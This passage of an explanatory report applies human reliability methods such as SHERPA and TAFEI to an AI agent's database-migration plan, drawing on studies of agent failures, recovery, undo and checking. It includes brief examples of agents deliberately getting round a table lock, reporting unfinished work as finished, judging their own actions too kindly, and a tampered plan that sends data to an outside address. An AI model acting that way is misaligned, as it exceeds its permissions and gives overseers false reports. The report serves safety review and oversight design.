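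The proportion of failures caused by wrong plans varies greatly with the work. Wrong plans caused six of the 39 failures in the online shop but none of the 42 in cloud services, where the agents followed a troubleshooting guide and had less planning to do. In *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026), mistakes in breaking down the task caused 34.48 per cent of the failures in one programming system, AutoGen-Code, and none in two other systems. Reviewers should spend most time on the plan question when an agent has devised the whole sequence itself.

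The kinds of failure researchers find also depend on where they look. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) compared 397 failures from research papers with 1,196 from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report faults. Planning failures made up 8.1 per cent of the failures from papers but 0.7 per cent of those from GitHub. Tool misuse rose from 2.8 per cent in the papers to 14.9 per cent on GitHub.

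Neither set shows how often agents fail in ordinary use. Programmers can easily report a command that crashes, but they may never notice a poor plan that ends in a mediocre result. Li and colleagues warn that such differences in reporting may explain the contrast. Their coding rule may also understate planning errors. They assign a failure to the stage where the fault began if the evidence shows it, and otherwise to the stage where the fault first became visible. If nobody kept the agent's plan, a planning error would probably count as an execution failure.

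#### Repetition and failures outside the agent

Step repetition accounted for 15.7 per cent of the failures that Cemri and colleagues classified, which is good evidence for adding HET's "task repeated" to the list. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), this failure doesn't arise in teams whose members each keep a private record of the work. That may be true of the team as a whole, but an agent can still repeat its own steps. Li and colleagues describe an agent that keeps retrying a failed command without using the error message.

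The evidence for the other missing errors is thinner. In the AgentRx study, 10 per cent of failures came from a category that covers information an agent invented, altered or left out. The study groups extra actions with missing ones as departures from instructions, so it has no separate figure for them. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* includes "hallucinated completion" in an industry list of failures, but gives no frequency for it. The name suggests an agent that reports unfinished work as finished.

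Li and colleagues attribute 47.5 per cent of the GitHub failures in their study to conditions outside the agent. The most common type of failure there, at 26.3 per cent, was the failure of an outside service or tool. SHERPA has no mode for these failures because its list describes what a person does, and an analyst normally assumes that the equipment works.

For each step that depends on another service, a reviewer can also ask what the agent will do if the service doesn't respond. In the database plan, the connection might drop halfway through the copy. If the agent then repeated the copy from the first row, it would duplicate half the customers. The reviewer could propose that the agent clear the new table before each attempt, after checking that it is the right one.

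#### How far to trust the percentages

Classifying a failure takes judgement, just as deciding whether an error is credible does. When two people independently classified 150 of Li and colleagues' GitHub failures, their agreement was 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Barke and colleagues report a higher 0.89, but for 30 runs and only nine categories. Li and colleagues use 65 categories, which probably makes agreement harder. Software may not solve the problem, because in *MAESTRO* (2026) several AI judges given the same runs and definitions still disagreed about the detailed causes.

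No single classification is complete either. Li and colleagues compared their 65 types with the 14 modes from Cemri and colleagues and found that 63 per cent of the GitHub failures and 67 per cent of the research failures belonged to types missing from the 14 modes. Much of the difference arises because Cemri and colleagues concentrated on how agents work together. A reviewer who used their list for a single agent would find several teamwork modes that never applied and no mode for a service outage.

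The figures also come from older systems. The online shop agents in the AgentRx study used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and Li and colleagues collected their GitHub records no later than August 2025. Newer agents may make the same kinds of error in very different proportions, so the classifications are better evidence for which errors to list than for how to rate them as low, medium or high.

### SHERPA for people working with AI

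Human Reliability, Embrey's consultancy, has proposed extending SHERPA to work that people and AI systems share. Its article *AI Agents and Human Performance*, by the consultant Dominic Furniss, describes changes to the task analysis, the failure modes and the performance shaping factors. The firm sells SHERPA services, and the article ends with an invitation to potential clients. The article includes no trial of the extended method, so there is no evidence yet that it helps analysts find more errors.

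The change to the task analysis is the most practical. In Furniss's example, an operator checks a reading and adjusts a valve, and a supervisor approves the change. When an AI system joins them, the three steps become seven:

| Step | Who does it |
|---|---|
| 1 Monitor the reading continuously | AI system |
| 2 Alert the operator to a deviation | AI system |
| 3 Review the recommendation | Operator |
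| 4 Confirm or override it | Operator |
| 5 Make the adjustment | AI system |
| 6 Monitor the result | Operator |
| 7 Review the AI system's log and approve | Supervisor |

An analyst can apply SHERPA's modes to each line and see where information passes between a person and the software. The table also shows that the operator no longer adjusts the valve but has to review, confirm and monitor. Furniss argues that people are poor at monitoring, especially when they rarely need to act, so automation may remove some errors while making missed checks more likely.

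His failure modes fall into three groups. AI system failures include invented information, wrong calculations, biased training data and misidentification. Interaction failures include lapses in monitoring, too much trust in the AI system, loss of skill, and confusion about what the system is doing. Design failures include rigid systems that force people into unsafe workarounds.

The list would be difficult to apply step by step because its groups mix errors that somebody could observe at a particular step, such as a wrong calculation, with causes, such as biased training data, and with loss of skill, which develops over months or years. Furniss also puts one example in the wrong group. An AI system that searched incident reports for patterns returned hundreds of "glass-related" incidents, most of which merely mentioned equipment with glass parts. He presents this as invented information,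 but the reports were real, so "Wrong information obtained" (R2) describes the error better.

The proposal is more helpful for identifying causes. Suppose the company adds a step to the database plan in which an employee must approve the deletion. The employee might approve it without looking at the counts, which SHERPA covers as an omitted check (C1). One possible reason, based on Furniss's list, is that the employee trusts the agent after 50 successful moves. A reminder would do little for someone who sees no need to look. Requiring the employee to enter both counts before the deletion can start would probably work better.

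Furniss also adds performance shaping factors for shared work, such as how often a person has to intervene, whether the AI system explains its decisions, and how much time the person has to take over when it fails. An analyst could use these to judge which errors are credible, as in PHEA.

### Deliberate departures

The error modes in SHERPA, PHEA and HET are meant for unintended errors, but people sometimes leave out a step on purpose. Most error lists have no mode for violations, though HERA lists "rule violation", and the European air traffic project behind TRACEr required a technique that could account for them.

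Furniss gives the example of an intensive care unit where nurses sometimes gave patients medicine without a prescription, against hospital rules, when the need was urgent and no doctor was available. They saw less risk if the nurse was experienced and the patient was already taking the drug. The researchers thought of a system that would let a nurse record the dose and alert a doctor to review it. The nurses replied that the hospital could not build their workaround into the system, because managers who learned of it would try to stop it.

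An analyst working from the hospital's rules would have listed "obtain a prescription" as a step and might have coded skipping it as an omission. A reminder would not help, because the nurses knew the rule. A computer system that refused every dose without a prescription could delay urgent treatment or push the nurses into a riskier workaround.

An AI agent can also break a rule deliberately. For example, it might remove a lock on the old table because the lock prevents it from copying the table and finishing the job. A reviewer who asked whether the agent could remove the lock by accident might reasonably answer no, so it would be better to ask whether any rule blocks the agent's goal and whether the agent has the means to get round it. The records of past failures offer little guidance on how often this happens, because Barke and colleagues do not separate deliberate departures from accidental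 ones.

Error modes are least useful when the plan itself has a harmful purpose. If somebody has tampered with the AI system, the database plan might include a seventh step that sends a backup to an outside address. The agent might send every row to that address on time, so none of SHERPA's modes would apply. The reviewer could catch the problem only by asking why moving the table requires an outside copy.

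## Filling in consequence and recovery for an AI-generated plan

Suppose the copy at step 3 of the database plan stops after 9,200 of the 10,000 customers. At step 4 the agent compares the counts, finds 800 customers missing and can copy the table again, so a reviewer would enter "Step 4" in SHERPA's recovery column. If the agent skips step 4, it tells the support team that the move has finished, and at step 6 it deletes the only complete list of customers. The recovery entry for the same error at step 3 should then be "None".

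A shallow comparison has the same result as a skipped one. If every phone number is in the wrong row, the counts still match, and step 6 destroys the correct numbers.

### A step, a signal and a deadline

A useful recovery entry for this plan needs three parts: the step at which somebody could notice the error, the signal that would reveal it, and the deadline, which is the last step before something irreversible happens. SHERPA's recovery column records only the first of these.

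| Error | Where it could come to light | Signal | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3: copy stops part of the way | Step 4 | The new table has fewer rows | Before step 6 |
| Step 3: staff add customers during the copy | Step 4 | The new table has fewer rows | Before step 6 |
| Step 3: copy goes into the wrong table | Step 4, if the agent counts the right table | The new table is empty | Before another program uses the wrong table |
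| Step 4: counts match but contents differ | Nowhere in the plan | Differences between individual rows | Before step 6 |
| Step 5: agent reports success although the counts differ | Nowhere in the plan | Staff can't find a customer | Before step 6 |
| Step 6: agent deletes a table with a similar name | Nowhere in the plan | Another program fails | None: the harm is immediate |

The signal also has to trigger an action, but the plan doesn't include one. The reviewer should add a rule, such as "if the counts differ, stop, empty the new table and copy again".

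Some recovery deadlines come before the old table is deleted. Once the company's website uses the new table, customers start changing their details there. Switching the website back to the old table is the simplest repair, but it would then lose those changes.

Evidence from simulated tasks suggests that many errors can't be repaired once they are made. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) examined 30 recorded runs to find when an agent's error stopped being repairable. In the nine runs where they could identify the exact moment, it was the erroneous action itself. In another 14, the agent could still have repaired the error at the end of the run. A reviewer can put errors that are immediately permanent, such as deleting the wrong table, in the "None" category and concentrate on preventing them. However, the simulated tasks rarely resemble the database plan, where a later deletion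 makes a repairable error permanent.

### What agents do after an error

A recovery entry assumes that the agent will act on the signal, but the evidence that it will is poor. Dokme's group collected 129 situations in which an agent had just made a mistake of its own, for example while serving a phone company's customers. Often the mistake produced no error message. When an agent switched on roaming for the wrong phone line, the system returned a success message. Twelve AI models then continued from the same situations with four levels of help: none, a notice that an error had occurred, the location of the error, or instructions for repairing it.

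With each of the first three levels, the models corrected about 2 per cent of the errors. With repair instructions they corrected 11 per cent. The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, recovered completely in 16 per cent of its attempts without help and 27 per cent with instructions. A complete recovery meant correcting the error without damaging anything else, finishing the task and, if there was a user, telling them about the error. Some errors could not be fixed, which lowers these figures. Where the researchers had shown that a fix existed, the best model with instructions recovered completely only 54 per cent of the time, in the two sets of tasks for which they report this figure.

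In the database plan, a mismatch at step 4 is therefore a weak safeguard if the agent has to work out the repair itself, so the reviewer should write the repair into the plan. A repaired error should also be checked again later, because some agents undid their own corrections. In one set of tasks, this happened in 13 of the 84 runs in which an agent with repair instructions had corrected the error.

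The repair can introduce a new error, most obviously when an agent repeats a request that had already worked. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, tested this by letting a change go through but withholding the confirmation from the agent. In 12 tasks, including a change to a database's structure, two small models succeeded 83.54 per cent of the time when there was no fault. In the trials where they had succeeded, they recovered from the fault only 46.72 per cent of the time. When the agents simply retried, they duplicated the effect in 53.33 per cent of trials. Two larger commercial models completed 79 per cent of the tasks when there was no fault but recovered less often than the small models, about 21 per cent of the time with simple retries.

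None of the retries duplicated the database change, because a rule in the database rejected the second attempt. The company could protect step 3 the same way by making the new table reject a second row with the same customer number. When Sah and colleagues also made every service detect and ignore repeated requests, recovery by the commercial models rose to 97.24 per cent, with no duplicates.

Interruptions in the middle of a change were much harder to recover from. In four tasks that allowed this test, agents that retried never recovered. Agents that first checked what had already happened recovered in only one task, which was not the database change. They could sometimes see part of the damage but had no suitable way to repair it. The safest design for step 3 is therefore a single transaction, which the database applies completely or not at all. An interrupted copy would then leave the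 new table empty, and the agent could start again.

### Which actions an agent can undo

Reviewers need to know which steps they can reverse before they can set any deadline. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes of action, each with a default rule for whether an agent may proceed. The examples here apply their classes to the database plan:

| Class | Example from the database plan | Default rule |
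|---|---|---|
| R0 No effect | Counting the rows | Act without asking |
| R1 Restorable | Changing a row that nobody else uses, after saving its old value | Act, then notify |
| R2 Compensable | Creating the new table, which the agent can remove again | Ask, or stay within a budget approved beforehand |
| R3 Hard to recover | Deleting the old table when only an administrator can restore the backup | Ask every time |
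| R4 Irreversible | Deleting the old table with no backup | Never act alone |

The class depends on the circumstances as well as the command, so deleting the old table moves from R4 to R3 if a backup exists. Assigning a class also takes judgement. Sufi reviewed 148 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had suggested, and agreed with the original draft on only 75 of them.

Waghmare and Sufi tested several undo commands on small databases, and the results show why "roll back" is a risky recovery entry. When an agent changed a row through one common tool, the database made the change permanent before the tool replied, so a later rollback command did nothing. In another test, the agent created a table and somebody then added a row to it. Removing the table restored the database to exactly its original state but deleted the other person's row. A test that only compared the database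 before and after would have counted this as a success.

They conclude that a step counts as recoverable only if there is a saved copy of the earlier state, permission to restore it, a tested way to do so, protection for later work, and no irreversible effect outside the system. A reviewer could check a backup of the old table against all five conditions. A backup made at step 1 fails the fourth, protection for later work, because staff can add customers between the backup and the deletion.

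#### Rewinding the agent and its files

Other researchers have built undo into the software that runs the agent. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that saves the agent's working memory and its files together at each decision. An agent that gets stuck can choose an earlier point, restore both, and continue with a short note about what went wrong. On 82 engineering tasks, this raised the success rate of one model, GPT-5.4, from 62.2 to 87.8 per cent.

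Restoring only the agent's memory gave a success rate of 43.9 per cent, worse than no rewind at all. The agent then continued as if its files had also been restored, when they still contained the later changes. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) warns of the opposite mismatch, where facts an agent remembers may be out of date after a restore. In the database plan, an agent that restores the old table may still remember that the counts match, so the plan should repeat step 4 after any restore.

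AgentRewind can restore files in the agent's own workspace but not changes to outside services, so it normally could not restore a company database or take back the message to the support team. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on continuously running agents, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and undoing outside effects was rarer still.

#### Delaying effects until the checks pass

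Software can hold back an effect that nobody can undo. *Atomix* (2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails a confirmation. If the flight booking fails, the agent can cancel the hotel and the car, but it can't recall the email. With Atomix, the agent uses its tools as usual, but the effects become permanent only when the software determines that the whole group is safe. *Cordon* (2026) describes a similar design that holds outside effects until the software has checked the complete task.

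In the database plan, this approach would delay the message at step 5 and the deletion at step 6 until the comparison had passed. The agent would then not announce a move that had failed. The delay would not help with the phone numbers in the wrong rows, because the software relies on its existing checks, which would not detect that error.

An undo step can fail like any other step. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that an undo step has its own permissions and depends on other operations. The reviewer should therefore add "restore the backup" to the task breakdown and apply the error modes to it. One obvious error to consider is restoring the wrong day's backup (A6).

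### One system that writes, executes and checks

The entry "Step 4" also assumes that the check is independent of the error. Suppose the copy goes wrong once in 100 moves and the check misses one faulty copy in ten. If the two failures are unrelated, a faulty copy gets through once in 1,000 moves. If whatever causes a faulty copy also makes the check miss it, a faulty copy gets through once in 100 moves, as if there were no check.

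This is a particular risk when one AI system does everything. A system that wrote "compare the counts" because it treats equal counts as proof of a good copy will interpret the result the same way. If it mistook an old test copy for the customer table at step 1, it may well use the test copy again at step 4, and the counts will match.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found direct evidence in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models judge their own work too kindly. They asked ten models to rate the same actions, presented either as material from a user in a new conversation or as something the model had just done. Models tended to rate an action as safer and more correct when it was presented as their own. In one test with computer code, they were five times more likely to approve a patch that followed a malicious hidden instruction when it was presented this way. Giving models more room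 to reason did not consistently reduce the bias.

The bias was strongest when a model rated an action it had just generated, and much weaker or absent when another model or a person had produced the action. Telling a model that it had written the action had little effect if the action appeared in a new conversation. An easy precaution is therefore to run step 4 in a new conversation that contains the two tables and the criteria for a match, but not the history of the copy.

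Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted identical mistakes in a user's message or in the model's own answer and found a similar pattern. Across 14 models, the rate of correct final answers was on average 64.5 per cent lower when the mistake was in the model's own answer. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake removed most of the difference. But on mistakes that models had made naturally, moving the mistake to a user's message helped them catch only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent. The models may not have known enough to recognise the rest, and a new conversation wouldn't fix that.

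A different model may have different knowledge. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 models on nine sets of problems and measured how much more often an answer was right if a checking model had accepted it. The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from a different family of models. The problems had known answers, which plans rarely have.

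Using a second model doesn't make the check fully independent. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a model acting as judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that in tests where models chose the better of two responses, judges from different companies shared errors about as much as judges from the same company. Approval from three models is therefore weaker evidence than approval from three independent reviewers.

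Ordinary software gives a more independent signal. A database can calculate a checksum (a short code that changes if the contents change) for each row, and comparing the codes would expose the misplaced phone numbers. Fixed rules can also check commands before they run. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested such rules on 9,930 commands. They caught 95.8 per cent of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0 per cent of the valid ones. But a command that deletes the wrong table is still valid, so the rule for step 6 would have to compare the table's name with the name in the approved plan.

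The agent also shouldn't decide whether to run the check. *When Tools Lie* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents solved mathematical problems with tools that sometimes returned false results. Agents that had to check reached 100 per cent accuracy, while those that could choose reached 80 per cent, partly because they checked too rarely.

### Consequence, probability and criticality

For an AI-generated plan, the consequence column should include effects on people and systems that don't appear in the plan. Deleting the old table too early affects the website and perhaps a billing program that reads the table once a month. The reviewer can find these dependencies in the database's access logs if the logs go back far enough to include the last billing run.

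Some consequences remain after a successful repair. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) uses the term "phantom compensation" for cases where somebody reverses an action but an outside effect of it survives. Suppose customers can't log in after the deletion and register again. Restoring the old table brings back their original accounts but leaves the new ones, so the company has duplicates to merge. The entry "Website fails until somebody restores the table" would be incomplete because it omits those duplicates. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) also describes recovery as sometimes limiting the damage rather than reversing it.

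Logs of past runs can replace an expert's memory when estimating probability. They should record each step's outcome, the model used, the table size and whether the connection dropped. A short log is weak evidence, since the true rate of incomplete copies could still be almost 5 per cent even if none occurred in the last 60 moves. Changing the model also weakens the evidence, because the new one may fail in different ways.

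Logs that record only whether the agent finished its task will miss silent errors. In one set of tasks in the study by Dokme and colleagues, 40 of 84 successful runs did not correct the original error, such as a duplicate payment. The company should therefore calculate its error rates from the state of the database after each move instead of from the agent's report.

The company should set the threshold for criticality before anyone reviews the plan. It might decide that an error is critical if it permanently loses or exposes any customer's record, or stops the website for more than ten minutes. An incomplete copy would then be critical, because the reviewer assumes that nobody will notice the missing records, but an unnecessary second count would not. A person should choose the threshold, because the system that wrote the plan could propose one that lets its plan pass.

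The five reversibility classes could be part of the threshold but shouldn't replace it. Waghmare and Sufi stress that an action can do serious harm before somebody compensates for it. If an agent charges a customer twice, the company can refund the money, but the customer may already have missed a rent payment.

### Remedies for software

SHERPA's four headings for remedies still work, but the remedies under them change:

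| Heading | For a person | For an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Clearer labels, separate controls | Narrower permissions, a rule against duplicate customers |
| Training | A course on what can go wrong | Better instructions or examples, or a different model, followed by new tests |
| Procedures | A checklist | Software that refuses to run step 5 until the comparison has passed |
| Organisation | Enough staff, clear responsibilities | A named person who approves deletions and has time to look |

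The substitute for training is the least satisfactory. An operator who has seen a chlorine leak may be careful for years, but an agent may not follow an instruction to "be careful with deletions". The company can test whether a new instruction reduces errors, but it should rely on permissions to control irreversible actions.

Requiring a person's approval has its own risks. Waghmare and Sufi applied one version of their rules to 1,209 recorded runs without attacks, and it would have required approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. Someone who answers that many requests may stop reading them. Very rare requests are also risky because of the monitoring lapses that Furniss describes in the Human Reliability article. The company could require approval only for the deletion and show the approver something specific to judge, such as a list of every program that has read the old table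 in the past month.

### Five states of the database

TAFEI helps the reviewer decide where to put permissions and approvals. The reviewer lists the states of the database instead of the agent's actions. Five states are enough for a first analysis: old table only, copied but unchecked, checked, users moved, and old table deleted. "Users moved" means the website and other programs use the new table while the old one still exists.

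In this matrix, L is a legal move, a dash is a move that can't happen in one action, and T1 to T7 are illegal moves. R marks a backward move that undoes an earlier one, which Stanton and Baber's kettle matrix leaves out. "Stall" means that the agent stays where it is because it has left out the next step:

| From / to | Old table only | Copied but unchecked | Checked | Users moved | Old table deleted |
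|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old table only | Stall | L | – | T1 | T2 |
| Copied but unchecked | R | Stall | L | T3 | T4 |
| Checked | R | T5 | Stall | L | T6 |
| Users moved | – | T7 | R | Stall | L |
| Old table deleted | – | – | – | – | End |

The original plan goes straight from "checked" to "old table deleted", which is T6, and no step leads to "users moved". The matrix therefore reveals the missing website switch, which the step-by-step search did not reveal, but only because the reviewer thought to include the "users moved" state.

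| Illegal move | What happens | What would make it impossible |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | The website switches to a table with no customers in it | Software allows the switch only after a successful comparison |
| T2 | The agent deletes every customer record | The agent has no permission to delete the old table |
| T3 | The website switches to a copy that may be faulty | Same as for T1 |
| T4 | The agent deletes records that may be missing from the copy | Same as for T2 |
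| T5 | Staff change the old table after the comparison | The old table accepts no changes from the start of the copy |
| T6 | The website loses the table it is still using | Same as for T2 |
| T7 | The website returns to the old table, and recent changes disappear | Software copies the recent changes back before the switch |

One permission removes three of the seven illegal moves. It works regardless of what the agent believes about the copy or how its instructions are worded, provided that the agent can't change its own permissions or use somebody else's account. T5 needs a different remedy because the agent doesn't cause it. It happens when staff add a customer or when customers make changes on the website. Blocking changes stops anyone from updating an account during the move, so the company may prefer to schedule the move at night.

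The move from "users moved" to "old table deleted" is legal, so the agent still needs a way to make it. A separate program could do the deletion after a named employee approves it. Approval alone doesn't make T6 impossible, because the employee may approve too soon. The program should also block the deletion until the checksums match and a full billing month has passed without any other program using the old table.

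The matrix is only as reliable as its state definitions. If "checked" means that the counts match, a copy with misplaced phone numbers passes through four legal moves and the customers lose their correct numbers. If "checked" means that the agent has reported a match, the agent can reach that state without comparing anything. The software that controls the moves should run the comparison itself.

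The company could also rename the old table for a month before deleting it. Any forgotten program that needed the table would fail as soon as it tried to use it, and an administrator could restore the name in seconds. Renaming adds a sixth state to the matrix, so the reviewer has to check for new illegal moves, such as deleting the table on the day it was renamed.

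## Having software apply the error lists

A reviewer can get through the 34 questions for the database plan in about half an hour. A longer plan can take most of a working day. The table counts SHERPA's questions for a plan of 40 steps:

| Class | Steps | Modes per step | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| Checking | 8 | 6 | 48 |
| Retrieval | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| Information communication | 3 | 3 | 9 |
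| Selection | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 40 | | 281 |

At a minute each, 281 questions take 4 hours and 41 minutes. Asking each one about the plan as well as its execution doubles that. A company whose AI systems proposed 20 such plans a day would need about 94 hours of daily review for the execution questions alone.

Software can take over some of this work. If an analyst describes the task and the system precisely enough, a program can list the possible errors and calculate the consequences of each. A language model can instead read the plan and answer the questions in words, which needs much less preparation, but nobody can prove that its answers are right.

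### Generating errors from a formal task model

A program needs an exact definition of an error before it can generate errors. *A task-based taxonomy of erroneous human behavior* (Bolton, 2017) defines an error as a departure from a formal task model. The model is a hierarchy of goals and steps, much like an HTA, but a computer can execute it. Each part of the task has a state, which is ready, executing or done. The analyst writes conditions for when a part may start, when it should repeat and when it has achieved its goal. The rest of the rules come from the order of the parts. An error occurs when a part changes state against these rules or doesn't change when it should.

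Bolton's main example is a coffee machine that uses pods:

| Kind of error | Departure from the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | A part counts as done too soon, or without starting | The user takes the full mug and leaves the used pod in the machine |
| Intrusion | A part starts when it shouldn't | The user adds water when the task is to collect the coffee |
| Restart | A part that is under way begins again | The user starts preparing the machine again halfway through |
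| Delay | A part doesn't start or finish when it should | The user lifts the handle and then pauses |
| Substitution | The user enters a wrong value, or the right one in the wrong place | The user puts in a tea pod instead of a coffee pod |
| Misremembrance | The user remembers something wrongly | A pilot remembers the wrong location |

The misremembrance example comes from a later helicopter study, because the coffee task has no step in which the user must remember anything.

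As the mug example shows, the exact rules add a cause to SHERPA's "operation omitted". Once the user takes the mug, the goal condition is met, but the pod is still in the machine and the machine is still on. The user responded to the main goal and overlooked the remaining parts. A designer could make the user remove the pod before the coffee comes out. The same analysis would show which condition a software agent ignored, without any assumption about attention or memory.

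Bolton's categories cover slips, in which a trained person knows the correct procedure but departs from it. Like SHERPA, they assume the task model is correct.

*A Formal Method for Assessing the Impact of Task-based Erroneous Human Behavior* (Bolton, Molinaro and Houser, 2019) describes software that adds these errors to a task model automatically. The analyst also builds a formal model of the device and its surroundings, and states a condition that must always hold. A program called a model checker then searches every state the combined model can reach. If the condition can fail, the program returns the sequence of events that breaks it. Otherwise, the search proves that the condition holds for that model, up to the number of errors the analyst allowed.

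One of their cases was a pump that gives hospital patients pain medicine. The software generated an error in which a practitioner enters the wrong value, and the search showed that the pump would then deliver an incorrect prescription. When they added a step in which somebody reviews the prescription before delivery, no single error could cause this. That search covered about 1.2 billion states and took nearly three hours.

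For the database plan, the condition could be that every customer is always in at least one complete table. The analyst would include the possibility that the copy stops early, and the software would generate the omission of step 4. The search would then return the sequence in which both happen and the agent deletes the only complete table. A SHERPA analyst would have to work out this sequence from separate rows.

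The analyst could also run the search with no errors allowed. If the analyst added a condition that the website must never depend on a deleted table, the database plan would violate it even if the agent carried out every step perfectly. As with the TAFEI matrix, this works only if the analyst thinks to include the website.

#### Thirty-nine ways to fire on friendly forces

The largest case Bolton and colleagues tested was a procedure for Apache helicopter pilots, who fly between targets, identify them and get clearance by radio before firing. They first confirmed that a pilot who follows the procedure never fires on a target on the friendly side of a border. They then allowed errors in one part of the task at a time. In 56 searches, which took 34 hours, they found 39 errors that could lead to friendly fire.

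The results group the 39 errors into ten types, so a designer doesn't have 39 separate problems to solve. One type accounts for 23 of the errors, and in it the pilot does something else instead of getting clearance. In another type, the pilot remembers the wrong location and gets clearance for that one. Bolton and colleagues report that this type matches real incidents in which Apache crews fired on their own side. They found no accidents matching the other nine types and had no helicopter to test them on. Those nine are possible in the model, but the study doesn't show that pilots would make them.

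The method therefore reverses SHERPA's order of work. The model checker first finds the errors with serious consequences, and a person then has to judge which of them are credible.

The searches that found the 39 errors took about eight minutes in total, because a search can stop at the first failure. Nearly all of the 34 hours of computing went to searches that had to cover every state to show that an error was harmless. A company that only wanted to catch bad plans quickly could stop each search after a minute, but it would then have no proof that the remaining plans were safe.

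#### What the formal method needs

The analyst must write the task model and the system model by hand, and an inaccurate model can produce a meaningless proof. The effort is worthwhile for the pump or the helicopter because thousands of people may use the same design, but an AI-generated plan may run only once. The method is more practical for a company that moves database tables every week, since it could keep one model of its databases and change only the plan. A language model could perhaps draft the formal model from the plan, but somebody would have to check the draft carefully, because a proof based on a model that misdescribes the database is worse than no proof.

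The number of states also limits this method. Bolton and colleagues tried small tasks whose steps could happen in any order or at the same time, which is the hardest case. Each additional error they allowed added about 56 states to a task with one action, about 4,500 with two actions and about 30 million with four. The number would grow much more slowly for a 40-step plan in a fixed order, but it would again grow quickly for an agent that runs several commands at once.

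The 2019 method also treats every generated error as equally important, however unlikely it is. *A formal method for including the probability of erroneous human task behavior* (Bolton, Zheng and Kang, 2021) combines the search with human reliability analysis so that an analyst can compute how likely each outcome is. For a new AI agent, the analyst would first need error rates that nobody has measured.

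### Asking a language model

A language model can start from the plan as written. The simplest method is to give it the 40 steps and the 24 error modes and ask for a completed table. Researchers have tried similar approaches with related techniques, and the results are worse than they first appear.

In the closest trial to SHERPA, *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026), Lee, Park and colleagues gave four models the same diagram of pipes and instruments and the same instructions. They compared the complete HAZOP worksheets the models wrote with one that experts had prepared. All four models scored above 86 per cent for similarity, and the cheapest cost about one cent per worksheet, but only 19 to 37 per cent of the scenarios were valid in meaning. The most productive model wrote about 34 scenarios per worksheet, of which 7 to 13 would be valid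 at those rates.

A generated safety worksheet can easily score high on similarity even when few of its scenarios are valid, because such worksheets use a small vocabulary. "Valve fails closed, loss of flow, operator intervenes" resembles a correct row whether or not that valve is on that pipe. Anyone testing a language model on SHERPA should therefore have people judge each row instead of measuring how closely the table resembles an expert's. Lee and colleagues also found that the models mostly proposed procedural safeguards. For an AI agent, that would probably mean many new instructions and few changes to permissions, although changing permissions is the stronger remedy.

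In *From Checklists to Chatbots*, Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025) examined whether a model can follow IDHEAS-ECA, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's method for analysing operators' reliability. They had Claude Opus 4.1 invent two accidents at a nuclear plant, both involving a broken steam generator tube, and apply the method to them. They gave the model no plant documents. Two experts in the method reviewed the analysis.

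The accident scenarios were technically coherent, with realistic procedures and plant responses, but the analysis was much weaker. The model skipped the narrative of events, the timeline and the task analysis, and went straight to a list of six operator failures. The experts would have treated two of the six as one failure and two others as parts of it. The model also used terms from other methods, gave some conditions a "positive" rating that IDHEAS-ECA doesn't have, and named the "dominant failure modes" before anyone had calculated a probability.

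Skipping the task analysis would be especially damaging in SHERPA, because every later entry depends on it. The small study tested one model on one type of accident, with no human analysis for comparison. The model also wrote the scenarios it analysed, so the study gives little idea of how well it would analyse somebody else's plant or plan.

#### Losing the thread between questions

Language models have also had trouble with two other techniques. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the analyst maps who or what controls each part of a system and asks how each control action could be unsafe. In the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), the analyst examines how ordinary variation in one activity affects others. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out both without help from an analyst. ChatGPT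 generally did better, but neither model applied systems thinking or followed up on its earlier answers.

SHERPA has fewer links between parts of the analysis than STPA or FRAM, so it might be easier for a model to apply. But a model that answers the 281 questions separately could still enter "Step 4" as the recovery for an incomplete copy, even after answering elsewhere that the agent might skip step 4.

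Other studies of the same techniques are somewhat more encouraging. In *Safety analysis in the era of large language models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used ChatGPT for STPA on automatic emergency braking and on a system for managing electricity demand. They found that instructions written specifically for STPA produced more relevant results, but that the output was generally more conservative and less comprehensive. In an exploratory study, *How can large language models assist with a FRAM analysis?*, Sujan, Slater and Crumpton prompted the models interactively on examples from healthcare and aviation and saw opportunities for analysts. They studied an analyst and a model working together, so their findings don't contradict the poor results that Kaya's group got from models working alone.

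#### Letting ordinary software build the table

Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues (2026), in *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems*, had three small language models invent aviation incidents. Each model was given an outcome, such as a declared emergency, and had to list contributing factors and write a short narrative. The researchers generated 200 incidents with each of 12 set-ups, and the share of invalid output ranged from 4 to 98 per cent. It was 13 per cent in the set-up they chose, which included three real reports as examples.

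An output counted as invalid only if it had the wrong format, left out required information, used values that weren't on the list or described a different outcome. To measure realism, the researchers compared each invented incident with the most similar of 1,993 real reports they had set aside. This is a reasonable test of whether the models imitate past incidents, but it is of little use to an analyst for judging an error that nobody has reported yet, because such an error would score lower for being unusual.

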